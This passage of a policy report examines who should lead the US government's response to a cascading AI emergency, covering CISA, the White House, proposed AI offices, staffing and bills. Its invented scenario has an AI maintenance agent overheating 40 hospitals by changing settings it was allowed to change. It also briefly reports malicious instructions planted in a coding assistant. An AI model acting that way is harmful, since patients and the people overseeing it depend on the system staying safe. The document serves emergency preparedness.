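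An internal memo of November 2 is more relevant to cascades because in it Andersen made understanding risky interdependencies between types of infrastructure a focus for fiscal year 2027, according to *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026). *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA's guidance to staff also outlines what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's own ability to respond. If CISA follows through, it could learn which hospitals and grid operators share a piece of software before that software fails.

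So far these are intentions, and a review that runs into the summer of 2027 won't help with an emergency this winter. The staff losses weaken the claim that the existing plans are ready to use, because a plan that assigns work to people who have left can only be partly carried out. But they don't show that a new AI body would do better, since it would also have to find experts and might well take them from CISA.

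### An industry coalition that wants to plan differently

Some companies that run essential services doubt that existing plans suit an emergency that hits several sectors at once. In February 2026, nine of them, including JPMorgan Chase, AT&T and Southern Company, launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, according to Utility Dive. The alliance wants companies to prepare for a "polycrisis", a national emergency that threatens many kinds of infrastructure together and has both physical and digital effects. Its executive director, Michele Guido, gave Cybersecurity Dive the example of a natural disaster in a region also under a major cyberattack, and said, "That's not how we plan."

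The companies had found that their strategies for a hurricane in one area weren't very useful in several emergencies at once. This seriously challenges the argument that a hospital without power needs the same help whatever the cause. The argument holds for one hospital, but help after a hurricane usually comes from places the storm missed. If a shared AI agent disables hospitals in many regions on the same morning, each still needs a generator. There may not be enough generators or crews for all of them, in which case somebody has to decide which hospitals go without.

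The alliance is working with CISA to add cooperation between sectors to the agency's playbooks. It also wants a protocol that settles who makes the main decisions for infrastructure companies in a national emergency, but it hasn't concluded that the government should discard its existing plans. In 2025 the administration abolished one of the main channels for companies to work this out with officials, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let them meet privately without antitrust worries. In May 2026 the Department of Homeland Security was still developing a replacement and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, wasn't answering the companies' questions about it.

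## The case for leadership from the White House

Deciding which hospitals go without a generator can mean overruling a department that wants the generators for something else. The health secretary can't overrule the energy secretary, and neither can give orders to the defense secretary, but the President can direct all three. Supporters of White House leadership conclude that the President's staff should lead from the first day, because any other leader would have to bring them the hardest disputes anyway.

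The President would also have to make several important decisions, whoever was leading. The President declares Stafford Act emergencies and makes the finding the Energy secretary needs before issuing grid security orders. Some decisions may involve other countries. In RAND's crisis exercise, players had to advise whether to treat China as an attacker or a partner, a question no single department could have settled.

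White House staff also have no hospitals, power lines or large networks of their own to protect. Other departments would therefore have less reason to suspect them of bias than to suspect the Secretary of Homeland Security, who oversees CISA and FEMA.

### How the National Security Council settles disputes

Congress created the National Security Council in 1947 to advise the President. By law its members include the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury. The health and homeland security secretaries attend if the President includes them, and their attendance would be essential in a cascading emergency.

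Most of the work happens in committees at three levels. Officials who handle a subject every day meet first, in a cyber incident as the Cyber Response Group. The next level is the Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of each department. The department heads meet as the Principals Committee, which the national security adviser normally chairs.

When departments disagree, the Council's staff write a short paper setting out the facts, the options and each department's position. Working-level officials try to settle the dispute first. If they can't agree, it goes to the deputies, and then to the principals. The national security adviser takes any remaining disagreement to the President. The committees have no legal power to give orders, so once the President decides, each department carries out its part under its own legal authority.

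In a crisis the deputies can meet by secure video and skip the lower level, so the process could take hours instead of weeks. Much of the speed comes from what departments expect the President to decide. A deputy who expects the President to rule against them has good reason to give way early. If nobody knows the President's view, or if two secretaries each expect the President's support, the dispute has to go to the President.

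By hour 24 of the invented 40-hospital scenario, the departments could disagree about disconnecting the building software, copying evidence, sharing scarce electricity and approaching the developer. The deputies could plausibly settle all four disputes in one afternoon meeting. The developer could still refuse to suspend the agent, because an agreement among departments doesn't bind a private company.

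White House leadership would probably have made little difference at hour 6. The Council's staff hear from every department, so they might connect the overheated operating theatres with the trouble at the base sooner than health or military officials would. But somebody would first have to report both problems to Washington, and at that hour the hospital engineers are still calling the software company.

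### Who received which task in 2026

President Trump divided the government's work on AI security between two documents in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is dated June 2 and mainly concerns defending computers against AI-assisted hacking. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* followed three days later and mainly concerns how the military and intelligence agencies adopt AI. The table lists the main tasks in each document.

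| Document | Task | Who leads | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Directives to strengthen civilian federal networks | Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 |
| Order | Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | July 2 |
| Order | Stronger defences for military networks | Defense | July 2 |
| Order | Classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, and a voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | August 1 |
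| Order | Deciding which models are "covered frontier models" | NSA director | No date |
| Order | Prosecuting people who use AI to hack | Attorney General | No date |
| NSPM-11 | Plan for access to advanced computing | The President's science adviser and budget director | September 3 |
| NSPM-11 | Partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI from theft and attack | Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director | October 3 |
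| NSPM-11 | Joint strategy for managing AI risks in national security agencies | Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director | October 3 |
| NSPM-11 | Reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management | October 3 |

A covered frontier model is one whose cyber abilities pass a threshold set through the classified tests. The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the director of CISA. Developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly avoids creating a compulsory licence. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the testing.

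The designation could help in an emergency, because officials would already have tested the model and would know whom to call at the company. But designation depends on a model's skill at cyber operations. The agent in the scenario causes harm by changing cooling settings it has permission to change, so the model behind it might never have been designated.

The clearinghouse began work in July under the name Gold Eagle. A release from the White House (2026) describes a system in which companies and agencies report software flaws, check them, decide which are most urgent and distribute the fixes. The system is also meant to keep organisations from duplicating each other's scans for flaws. Treasury, CISA and the Department of Defense run it with industry, using powers and money they already had. The Congressional Research Service noted that Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year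 2027 money for Gold Eagle.

Gold Eagle appears to be the coordination group described in Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story of July 15. The group brings together leading AI developers and companies that provide essential services. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said it included developers of open-source models but did not name them.

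These contacts would help anyone leading a response, but the group's work is to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. In the scenario, an ordinary scan would find no flaw in the software, because the problem is that the agent chose the wrong settings. Gold Eagle's staff could help the health department reach the developer, but they have no mandate to decide which hospital gets a generator.

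### Whether either document names an emergency leader

Neither document does, at least in its public text. The order opens by calling for "coordinated action" across agencies, but every task it assigns is preparation, testing or law enforcement. Both documents also leave agencies' legal powers unchanged.

NSPM-11 comes closer because it defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from failures of AI systems, including malfunctions and attacks. The public text never uses the term again, however, so it gives nobody the job. A classified annex, due by September 3, might assign it, but the assignment would be of limited use in a cascade to hospital and utility staff who weren't allowed to read it.

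The definition is also too narrow for a cascading emergency. It covers poor performance by AI systems and loss of their data, so the responsible official would mainly work on restoring the AI. In the scenario, restoring the agent is much less urgent than restoring cooling at 40 hospitals.

Neither document gives the health department a task, and the department was not among the recipients of NSPM-11. The order mentions hospitals only among the organisations, such as "rural hospitals", that CISA should help to obtain security tools. The order gives the Department of Energy no task either. NSPM-11 gives it several, such as helping to plan secure computing facilities and applying AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for AI in science. None of these tasks is about keeping the electricity on during an AI emergency.

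The division of tasks is reasonable for a government that was worried in June about hacking and falling behind in military AI. It would be a poor guide to leadership in a cascade, because two of the departments with the most to do would start with no assigned role in the AI side of the response, though they would still have their ordinary duties under existing emergency plans.

One provision of NSPM-11 could slow a response. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is sensible protection in a war, but if the base in the scenario had bought the agent on those terms, the developer might need approval before suspending it there, and the agent would keep changing settings in the meantime. If someone at the White House knew that approval was needed, the White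 House would be well placed to get it quickly.

The National Security Council has only a small part in these documents. Horizon reports that the Council's cyber staff were not central to drafting the order and that the order gives the Council no role. The order does require CISA to consult the national security adviser about its directives, and under NSPM-11 the adviser reviews the joint strategy on AI risks. Neither provision puts the adviser in charge of responding to a crisis, although the Council's committees could still meet during one.

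### The Super Intelligence Force

Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on October 4. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The group is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers, according to Fortune.

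Trump described the Force's job as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" in a sentence about keeping America ahead in AI, protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Without that context, the quoted phrase might suggest a crisis leader. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also describes Clayton's new role in terms of policy, as leading "broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions".

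The Force has no announced operational role in a crisis. Its 120-day assignment is to analyse and report on AI's risks and opportunities, as DiMolfetta explains. When the members adopted their charter, they also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers. Gold lists its three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
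- biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses;
- control of AI models and accountability for them.

The range is wider than that of the June order, which was almost entirely about cybersecurity, and could bring health officials into the discussion at last. The choice of authors is more awkward, because in June the panel's members included the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Both know the technology well but have money at stake in how strictly the government controls AI models.

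The Force may still help to settle who leads. Wasinger and Yang (2026) write in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that the Force's recommendations will reportedly cover how companies report AI incidents and how Washington should respond. A recommendation in February 2027 would not change anyone's duties unless Trump adopted it. In an emergency before then, Trump might well turn to Clayton anyway, as the official already in charge of AI policy, but Clayton would have to improvise with a group that Trump had assembled to write a report.

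### Small staffs and shifting influence

An obvious objection is that White House offices are too small to run an emergency. The Office of the National Cyber Director has a few dozen staff, and Horizon reported in June that some of the office's AI specialists had recently left. The law caps the National Security Council's policy staff at 200, and the administration cut that staff sharply in 2025. These offices have no generators or repair crews, and few of their staff have run a hospital or a control room.

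Supporters can reply that White House staff would only need to set priorities and settle disputes, while FEMA, the health department and the utilities ran operations. The expert reserve that NSPM-11 calls for could eventually supply technical advice at short notice.

The reply works if few disputes reach the White House. Suppose the agent had affected 400 hospitals instead of 40, and one in ten had a dispute that only the deputies could settle. At 15 minutes each, those 40 disputes would take ten hours, on a day when the deputies would probably have other business. It would be better for them to set one rule, such as serving hospitals with patients on ventilators first, and let health officials apply it. The case for White House leadership is therefore strongest when there are a few large disputes to settle.

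A second difficulty is that influence in the White House depends more on people than on offices. According to Horizon, chief of staff Susie Wiles was a central figure in the response to Mythos in the spring of 2026. Vice President JD Vance questioned technology executives about the security of AI models, though his office received no formal task in June. David Sacks, who had left his post as the administration's AI adviser but co-chaired the outside panel, reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version of the order.

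The delay weakens the assumption that a single staff speaks for the President. A hospital official calling the White House in April, June or November might have needed a different person each time. A department that disliked one adviser's decision could also look for another adviser who would take its side. The delay doesn't prove that the White House would be slow in an emergency, because writing an order takes longer than managing a crisis.

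Informal influence can be useful in an emergency, because a chief of staff who sees the President every day can get a decision faster than an official with a more senior title but less access. The President could keep that advantage and still put in writing who chairs the response. Departments would then know whose decisions to follow, even if the chair privately relied on somebody else to reach the President.

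### An intelligence chief in the lead, without CISA

Clayton's appointment raises a different problem because the Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies, which deal mainly with foreign threats. The director's office normally supplies analysis in a cyber incident, and it doesn't have the health department's contacts with hospitals or CISA's with utilities. Some companies may also hesitate to give customer lists and network records to an intelligence official, especially if the cause looks like a software mistake. A delay in getting those records would make it harder to find other affected sites.

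Clayton is a less unusual choice for the job than his title suggests. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and later served as the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan, so he knows domestic regulation. Intelligence would also matter early, when officials would be trying to determine whether a foreign state was responsible. Because his post requires Senate confirmation, Trump could legally delegate some presidential powers to him.

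These points make Clayton a reasonable head of a policy review. They are less persuasive as reasons for him to lead in a domestic emergency, partly because he would lack the neutrality that White House staff are supposed to offer. His own office would supply the intelligence on the cause, and he would have to weigh it against reports from engineers and doctors. If the intelligence agencies suspected sabotage and the software company suspected a mistake, he would be judging a dispute in which his own agencies had taken a side.

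CISA's absence from the Force is harder to defend. One subject of the report the Force commissioned is critical infrastructure protection, which CISA coordinates nationally. Yet Geller found that the administration had left the agency out of public discussions of the group. The members named in October also included no official from the health or energy department.

A defender of the Force could answer that a small group works faster and can invite CISA whenever it needs advice. CISA would also still lead asset response in a major cyber incident, whoever sat on the Force. But the Force's recommendations may determine how the government handles such incidents in future. Even after its staff losses, CISA has practical knowledge that the four announced members probably lack, such as which infrastructure companies answer calls at night.

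### What a White House leader would need

The administration already describes its work as centrally coordinated. *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a White House release from late November, refers to a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort" to modernise federal systems. That effort could succeed without settling who would lead in a crisis.

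In September, before Trump named Clayton, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), two infrastructure security specialists at Auburn University's McCrary Institute, set a more demanding standard in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*. They warned that a new title or organisation would achieve little "without clear objectives, authorities and accountability". They wanted companies to report serious incidents rapidly to the government and affected organisations. They also wanted designated authorities to be able to limit or suspend high-risk AI development when developers could not adequately control the risks.

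By that standard, the Force has a clear objective, to produce its recommendations, and it answers to the President and the chief of staff. But it lacks authority to act in an emergency. Trump could give it some of that authority by telling departments to follow Clayton's decisions, but he hasn't publicly done so.

Cilluffo and Sellers think a clear mission matters more than whether responsibility sits with an AI czar, an "AI Force" or existing agencies. That seems right for safety rules, which several agencies can enforce at the same time. The choice of leader matters more in an emergency, because two officials with clear missions can still both need the same generator.

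A short presidential directive could fill most of the gap. It could name the chair of the response and require the health, energy and defence departments and CISA to attend meetings. It could give departments two hours to resolve an urgent dispute before the dispute moves up a level, and tell them to follow the chair's decision until the President, who may be asleep or travelling, can review it. The directive still could not compel a private hospital or an AI developer to comply.

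Trump could sign such a directive this winter without waiting for Congress. It would not give the government any new experts, and how well it worked would depend on the chair's relationship with the President. The next President could withdraw it on their first day in office.

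## The case for a permanent lead agency or AI emergency office

The president can appoint a chair overnight, but that doesn't give the chair colleagues who have worked together before, a tested plan or the mobile number of the right engineer at an AI company. Supporters of a permanent body think these matter more than the title. In the invented 40-hospital scenario, a leader appointed at hour 24 would inherit a blackout, a shortage of generators and an AI agent that might still be changing settings for other customers. That leader would spend the first few hours finding out who at the developer can suspend the agent and which federal employees understand such systems. An official who had held the job for two years would probably already know.

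Companies are also likely to share more information with officials they know. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, mentions a frontier developer that reportedly received legal advice against helping the government test for chemical, biological and similar dangers, because of possible liability and regulation. A company that has received such advice may not want to open its logs on the first day of an emergency to officials it has never worked with.

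Bailey (2026) makes a similar complaint about ordinary policy in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*. After the government ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users, Bailey wrote that the United States had no reliable way to measure the risks of frontier models, no agreed process for acting on them and "no institution built to do either".

A permanent lead agency or AI emergency office may not develop on its own. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies and agencies spend too little on preparation because everybody benefits a little while the costs fall on a few. The paper recommends borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations make commitments in advance, share protocols and have regular places to meet. If Mengesha is right about underspending, the President or Congress will have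 to set up and fund such arrangements for AI.

Most proposals for a permanent body take one of two forms. Some would make AI a critical infrastructure sector with its own lead agency. Others would create or strengthen an office that prepares for AI emergencies.

### AI as a critical infrastructure sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made the most detailed case for a new sector in August 2026. It used a four-part test that CISA proposed in 2021. The test requires that the assets form a coherent group with common functions, that their loss would be debilitating for the country, that existing rules are failing to manage the risks, and that the sector would benefit from designation.

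ARI defines the AI sector as the organisations, facilities and technologies whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. The sector includes model developers, AI data centres, makers of specialised chips and platforms that deliver models to customers. ARI finds no regulator whose authority matches the sector's particular risks, such as poisoned training data and theft of model weights.

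As evidence of danger, ARI cites a July 2025 attack in which malicious instructions were slipped into an official version of Amazon's coding assistant that had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. ARI also cites Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. The coding assistant is the better example because it shows how far one compromised AI product could reach, whereas a missile can hit any data centre, whether or not it runs AI.

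The President would make the designation in a national security memorandum. According to ARI, several changes would follow:

- A sector risk management agency for AI would work with the industry and other departments, and help to write security standards.
- Officials would identify the AI companies whose failure would do most damage and give them priority for help.
- Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share their findings with companies where the law allowed.
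- AI companies would have to report serious cyber incidents under a 2022 law.

ARI's report calls for an "AI-specific" agency without naming one. Jessica Maksimov, one of its two authors, named CISA as the best choice in an interview for CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. CISA already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross sectors. Maksimov wanted an agency with "coordination authority across all other departments", which matches CISA's formal role. But CISA can give civilian departments orders only about the security of their own computer systems. It would also be taking on a ninth sector after losing nearly a third of its staff.

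### What designation would change in an emergency

The main objection is that designating an agency to protect a sector doesn't put it in charge of an emergency response. The health department is already the lead agency for the hospital sector, but it can't order a private hospital to move its patients. CISA would have similarly limited authority over AI developers. Nothing on ARI's list settles who would lead if an AI failure disrupted both hospitals and the grid.

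Elections are a useful precedent. In January 2017, after Russian interference in the 2016 campaign, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson designated election systems as critical infrastructure. Some state officials feared a federal takeover, and Johnson assured them that the designation brought no federal regulation or control. Federal, state and local officials did not set up their coordinating council until October. In 2025 CISA cut back its election work and the staff who did it, even though the designation remained in place.

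Designation would still help in the 40-hospital scenario. By hour 24, the software company has found the AI agent's changes, and CISA would probably have a contact at the agent's developer who could list the developer's other customers. But the software company, which holds the logs, would be outside the new sector because its main business is building management. The reporting law would help less. It gives companies 72 hours to report, and power is back by then in the scenario. It also may not cover an agent that had permission to change the settings.

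Another objection is that AI overlaps existing sectors. The government considered adding sectors for space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology) but rejected both in 2024. According to ARI, officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one didn't make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks weren't unique enough. ARI replies that space already had regulators and that AI faces threats found nowhere else. This reply is fair on the bioeconomy but less convincing on space, because AI is spread through other sectors at least as widely as satellites are.

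Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop that choosing a federal lead for AI security would start a turf war. The Commerce and Treasury departments have both played prominent roles in AI policy under President Trump. Hayden had seen the same fight over space, where everyone in government had to agree on the main agency before the paperwork could move. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, thought CISA was well placed to lead, but he warned against telling a new AI sector to work like the other 16 sectors, which are "all over the place" in how they operate.

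A programme the Department of Homeland Security launched in July 2026 may provide much of the benefit sooner. ANCHOR-CI lets CISA call meetings with companies at short notice and, according to Hayden, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could therefore bring the main frontier developers into the information technology sector without waiting for a presidential memorandum or a decision on which agency is responsible for AI. That seems a better first step than creating a seventeenth sector, though it would not settle who leads in an emergency.

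### An office for AI emergencies

Wasil and colleagues propose an office devoted solely to AI emergencies. It would forecast dangerous capabilities, talk regularly with frontier developers, write emergency plans and coordinate with other agencies. It would also advise Congress on gaps in preparedness and alert the President and the national security advisers when an emergency began. Its staff would include AI specialists, emergency planners and people with defence experience.

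Wasil and colleagues suggest that the plans include simple flowcharts, guidance on the most important actions, and contact details for officials at AI companies, cloud computing providers and national security agencies. The paper also recommends that officials regularly interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps every month, and that the government set up a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency when someone describes one. Both measures could supply the office with information.

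The office would raise the alarm and help a leader prepare, but it would not lead the response itself. In the paper's account, the President and senior advisers would make the big decisions after the alarm, and the government would still have to choose who leads. The paper doesn't specify which department would house the office or how many people it would need.

In the 40-hospital scenario, the office could have given the software company a number to call once the company suspected the agent, but it might not have had a suitable plan. An office that forecasts dangerous capabilities would naturally watch for models that are good at hacking or biology, and could easily overlook a maintenance agent that misjudges cooling settings. Its planners would need to study where companies use AI as well as what the newest models can do.

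### What became of the pandemic office

Wasil and colleagues model their proposal on the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created by law in December 2022 to coordinate the government's preparations and advise the President. In 2018, the first Trump administration had merged an earlier White House pandemic team into another part of the National Security Council staff, and critics blamed that decision when COVID-19 arrived. The earlier team had been easy to remove because no law required it, so a statute looked like the remedy.

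President Biden opened the office in July 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general. In 2024 it helped coordinate the response to bird flu in dairy cattle. After Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, its staff left and the administration replaced few of them. Gerald Parker, a biosecurity specialist who led the White House's pandemic work, resigned that summer. According to news reports, the office still existed in law but had almost no staff.

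This weakens the claim that a permanent office would be there when an emergency came. CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates advanced AI models, had no statute of its own, yet it survived the same change of President. The administration renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a mission that fitted the administration's AI policy. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that being useful to the current President may protect an office better than a law does.

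Congress could write a stronger law for an AI office by requiring a minimum number of career staff, giving the director a fixed term and mandating a public report whenever a senior post stays empty for more than 60 days. Placing the office in a department would probably also make it more durable, but its director would then find it harder to reach the President quickly.

### Three other proposals

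The November 2025 proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) also centres on CAISI, which would become the "interagency lead for AI risks" and work alongside agencies that know particular fields. CNAS wants Congress to give CAISI $59.2 million a year, compared with the $10 million to $20 million it received in fiscal year 2025.

The National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would jointly lead a separate working group to bring the agencies together. CNAS offers the Cyber Response Group as a model because that group meets regularly, not only in a crisis. The new group would write playbooks listing the government's powers and the route for urgent warnings. It would also report to Congress, quarterly at first.

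The design sensibly separates technical advice from policy decisions. But it doesn't assign anyone to run the response, and a group with two chairs could be slow to settle a dispute between departments. In June 2026 the administration took a different approach and put Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA in charge of classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, which CNAS would have expected CAISI to lead.

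The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, focuses on planning and finds that no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report some AI incidents, but the group points out that "reporting is not response". It works with officials to test how well existing laws would work in a crisis. It also wants a national database of AI incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). A database would help investigators find earlier cases of an AI agent wrongly changing settings, but it wouldn't establish who should lead.

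The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, also wants a larger CAISI. The institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends giving CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year and a firm basis in law, partly so that a future administration can't change its mission. CAISI would act as a "technical strike team" for other agencies and a "front door" for companies that want the government's help. The institute also wants Congress to authorise the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, which studies how foreign adversaries use new technology.

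These proposals are mainly about foresight, faster adoption of AI and competition with China. A technical team that other agencies already knew would be valuable 24 hours into an emergency. The "front door" would be less clearly useful, because an office whose job was to help AI companies succeed might hesitate to press one to suspend a product.

| Proposal | Permanent arrangement | Main work | Who would lead the emergency response |
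|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | A lead agency for a new AI sector, preferably CISA | Protecting AI companies, data centres and supply chains | Not settled |
| Wasil and colleagues | An AI emergency preparedness office | Forecasts, plans and contacts | The President and senior advisers make the main decisions |
| CNAS | A larger CAISI and a White House working group | Technical advice, playbooks and coordination | Not settled |
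| The Future Society | Emergency plans and an incident database | Testing existing laws and learning from incidents | Not settled |
| America First Policy Institute | A larger CAISI and the Bureau of Emerging Threats | Foresight and technical help | Not settled |

CNAS and the America First Policy Institute have different politics, so their agreement on CAISI is encouraging for supporters of a permanent centre of expertise. The institute counted only 20 to 30 full-time employees at CAISI. Even a much larger CAISI would have to leave consequence management to the departments that handle it now.

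### Agreements, lists of leads and contact lists

Much of what these bodies would do is paperwork that the government could begin now, such as written agreements that set out which agency does what when their responsibilities overlap. The agreement between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and FEMA is a good model. Under it, FEMA judges whether communities around a nuclear plant have adequate emergency plans, and the commission considers that judgement when it makes decisions about the plant.

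For AI emergencies, CISA and the health department could agree that health officials get 30 minutes to object before CISA orders hospital software offline, and name the official who would hear the objection. Such an agreement can settle the order of steps before an emergency puts staff under strain, though it can't give either agency new legal powers.

Britain has a broader tool, a published list that names a lead government department for each main type of emergency. For example, the environment department leads on flooding, the health department on pandemics, and the energy department on the loss of electricity. The same department normally leads on planning beforehand, so it has a reason to build contacts and train staff. If it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates between departments, can decide.

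American planners already do something similar for radiation emergencies, assigning the lead according to where the radioactive material came from. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission leads for material from plants it licenses, and the Department of Defense leads for material from weapons in its custody.

A list of lead departments works best when officials can recognise the hazard and most of the harm falls within one department's remit. A cascading AI emergency may meet neither condition. In July 2024, Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry recommended abolishing the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole of government and society, and having the Cabinet Office lead preparation for them instead. The government has kept lead departments but given the Cabinet Office a larger role in the widest emergencies.

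An American list could avoid part of this problem by describing what officials see instead of what caused it. One entry might read "unexplained failures of computer-controlled equipment in two or more sectors". The agency named beside it would lead until the President chose another. At hour 6 of the scenario, that agency could take charge as soon as somebody compared the hospitals' reports with the grid operator's, even if nobody knew that an AI agent was involved.

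A contact list would cost even less. For each frontier developer and large cloud provider, it would name someone who answers at 2 a.m., a deputy, and whoever can suspend a product. People change jobs often in the AI industry, so someone would have to call every number every few months to keep the list current. A permanent office would be good at this dull work, which busy agencies tend to put off.

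### Surge staffing

A leader also needs experts, and the government can't hire them during a short emergency. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the Institute for Law & AI, found that even three of the more promising ways to bring in outside specialists quickly routinely take three to six months. If officials had started hiring at hour 24 of the July scenario, the first recruits would have arrived in October.

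Each route has its own limits:

- Exchanges under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act let agencies share the cost of borrowed staff, but the law excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is.
- Expert and consultant appointments are open to people from companies, but those people may not do work that regular employees already do.
- Schedule A appointments, which skip the usual competitive hiring process, allow a wider range of work but give the agency no way to share the cost with an employer.

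Security clearances add to the delay. The institute reports that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest levels can take from six months to more than a year. Many AI experts in the United States aren't citizens and can't get a clearance. Others own shares or stock options in AI companies, which can create a conflict of interest they would have to resolve before entering public service for even a few weeks.

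Keeping hundreds of specialists on the permanent payroll would avoid the delay but cost a great deal. According to CNAS, the highest salary in the relevant part of the 2025 budget request from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was $164,000. OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its evaluation team.

The Institute for Law & AI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Members would keep their ordinary jobs, get clearances in advance, train together and serve for short periods when called. The institute suggests that the corps could be based in the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST. A smaller proposal is to keep experts on retainer under "zero-hour" contracts that an agency can activate at once.

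The America First Policy Institute proposes a similar Tech Force Reserve, whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year. It suggests spending $100 million on a trial at the Department of Defense. NSPM-11, the administration's June memorandum on AI in national security, also calls for a reserve of outside experts.

A reserve of experts would still have trouble when their employers also needed them. If a widely used model failed, its developer would want every engineer who understood it, and the government would want some of the same people. Engineers from a rival company would be easier to borrow, but the developer might refuse to show them its logs. The reserve's managers would need to settle confidentiality terms with the developers in advance.

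The hiring delays are strong evidence for preparing early but weaker evidence for a permanent lead agency, because a reserve could serve FEMA, the health department or a White House chair equally well.

### Bills in Congress

Three proposals from the summer of 2026 come close to creating a permanent body or naming a leader, but none combines the two.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft dated June 2, not yet a formally introduced bill. The draft would establish CAISI in law and give it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. That averages $100 million a year, the top of the America First Policy Institute's range. CAISI would oversee frontier developers' transparency and outside audits, which would give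 it the knowledge and contacts an emergency leader needs. But the oversight rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act on June 10. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026), the bill would require CISA and the sector agencies to update the plans for all 16 existing sectors within a year, then reassess them every two years. It adds no AI sector, so it builds on the present system. Regular updates would improve on a national cyber response plan that is ten years old, but separate plans for 16 sectors could still leave out failures that spread from one sector to another.

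Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July that would require developers to build "kill switches" into powerful models. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when the government should intervene in an emergency, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce secretary, according to Lieu's office (*OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action, Bipartisan House Bill*). The bill would not require consulting the health or energy secretaries, although stopping a model could affect hospitals and utilities that depend on it. The Homeland Security secretary's role would cover only containment, so departments could still disagree about who should direct generators and ambulances.

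## Did unclear leadership worsen past emergencies?

Supporters of the existing plans, of White House leadership and of a permanent body disagree about whether naming a leader in advance changes how an emergency turns out. Four emergencies since 2020 offer some evidence: COVID-19, the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, the cyberattack on Change Healthcare and the CrowdStrike outage. Each involved several departments, though none began with an AI system.

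### The rehearsal before COVID-19

In August 2019 the health department ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which a new strain of bird flu reached Chicago from China and spread across the country. The scenario forecast 586,000 American deaths. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part.

Federal pandemic plans named the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) as lead agency, but officials disagreed about what it led, according to the HHS *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). Some thought HHS led the whole response, while others thought it led only the medical work and FEMA led consequence management. When participants divided leadership this way during the exercise, federal agencies and states didn't know where to send information. HHS and FEMA also each sent the White House briefings for senior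 leaders, which left people unsure whose were official.

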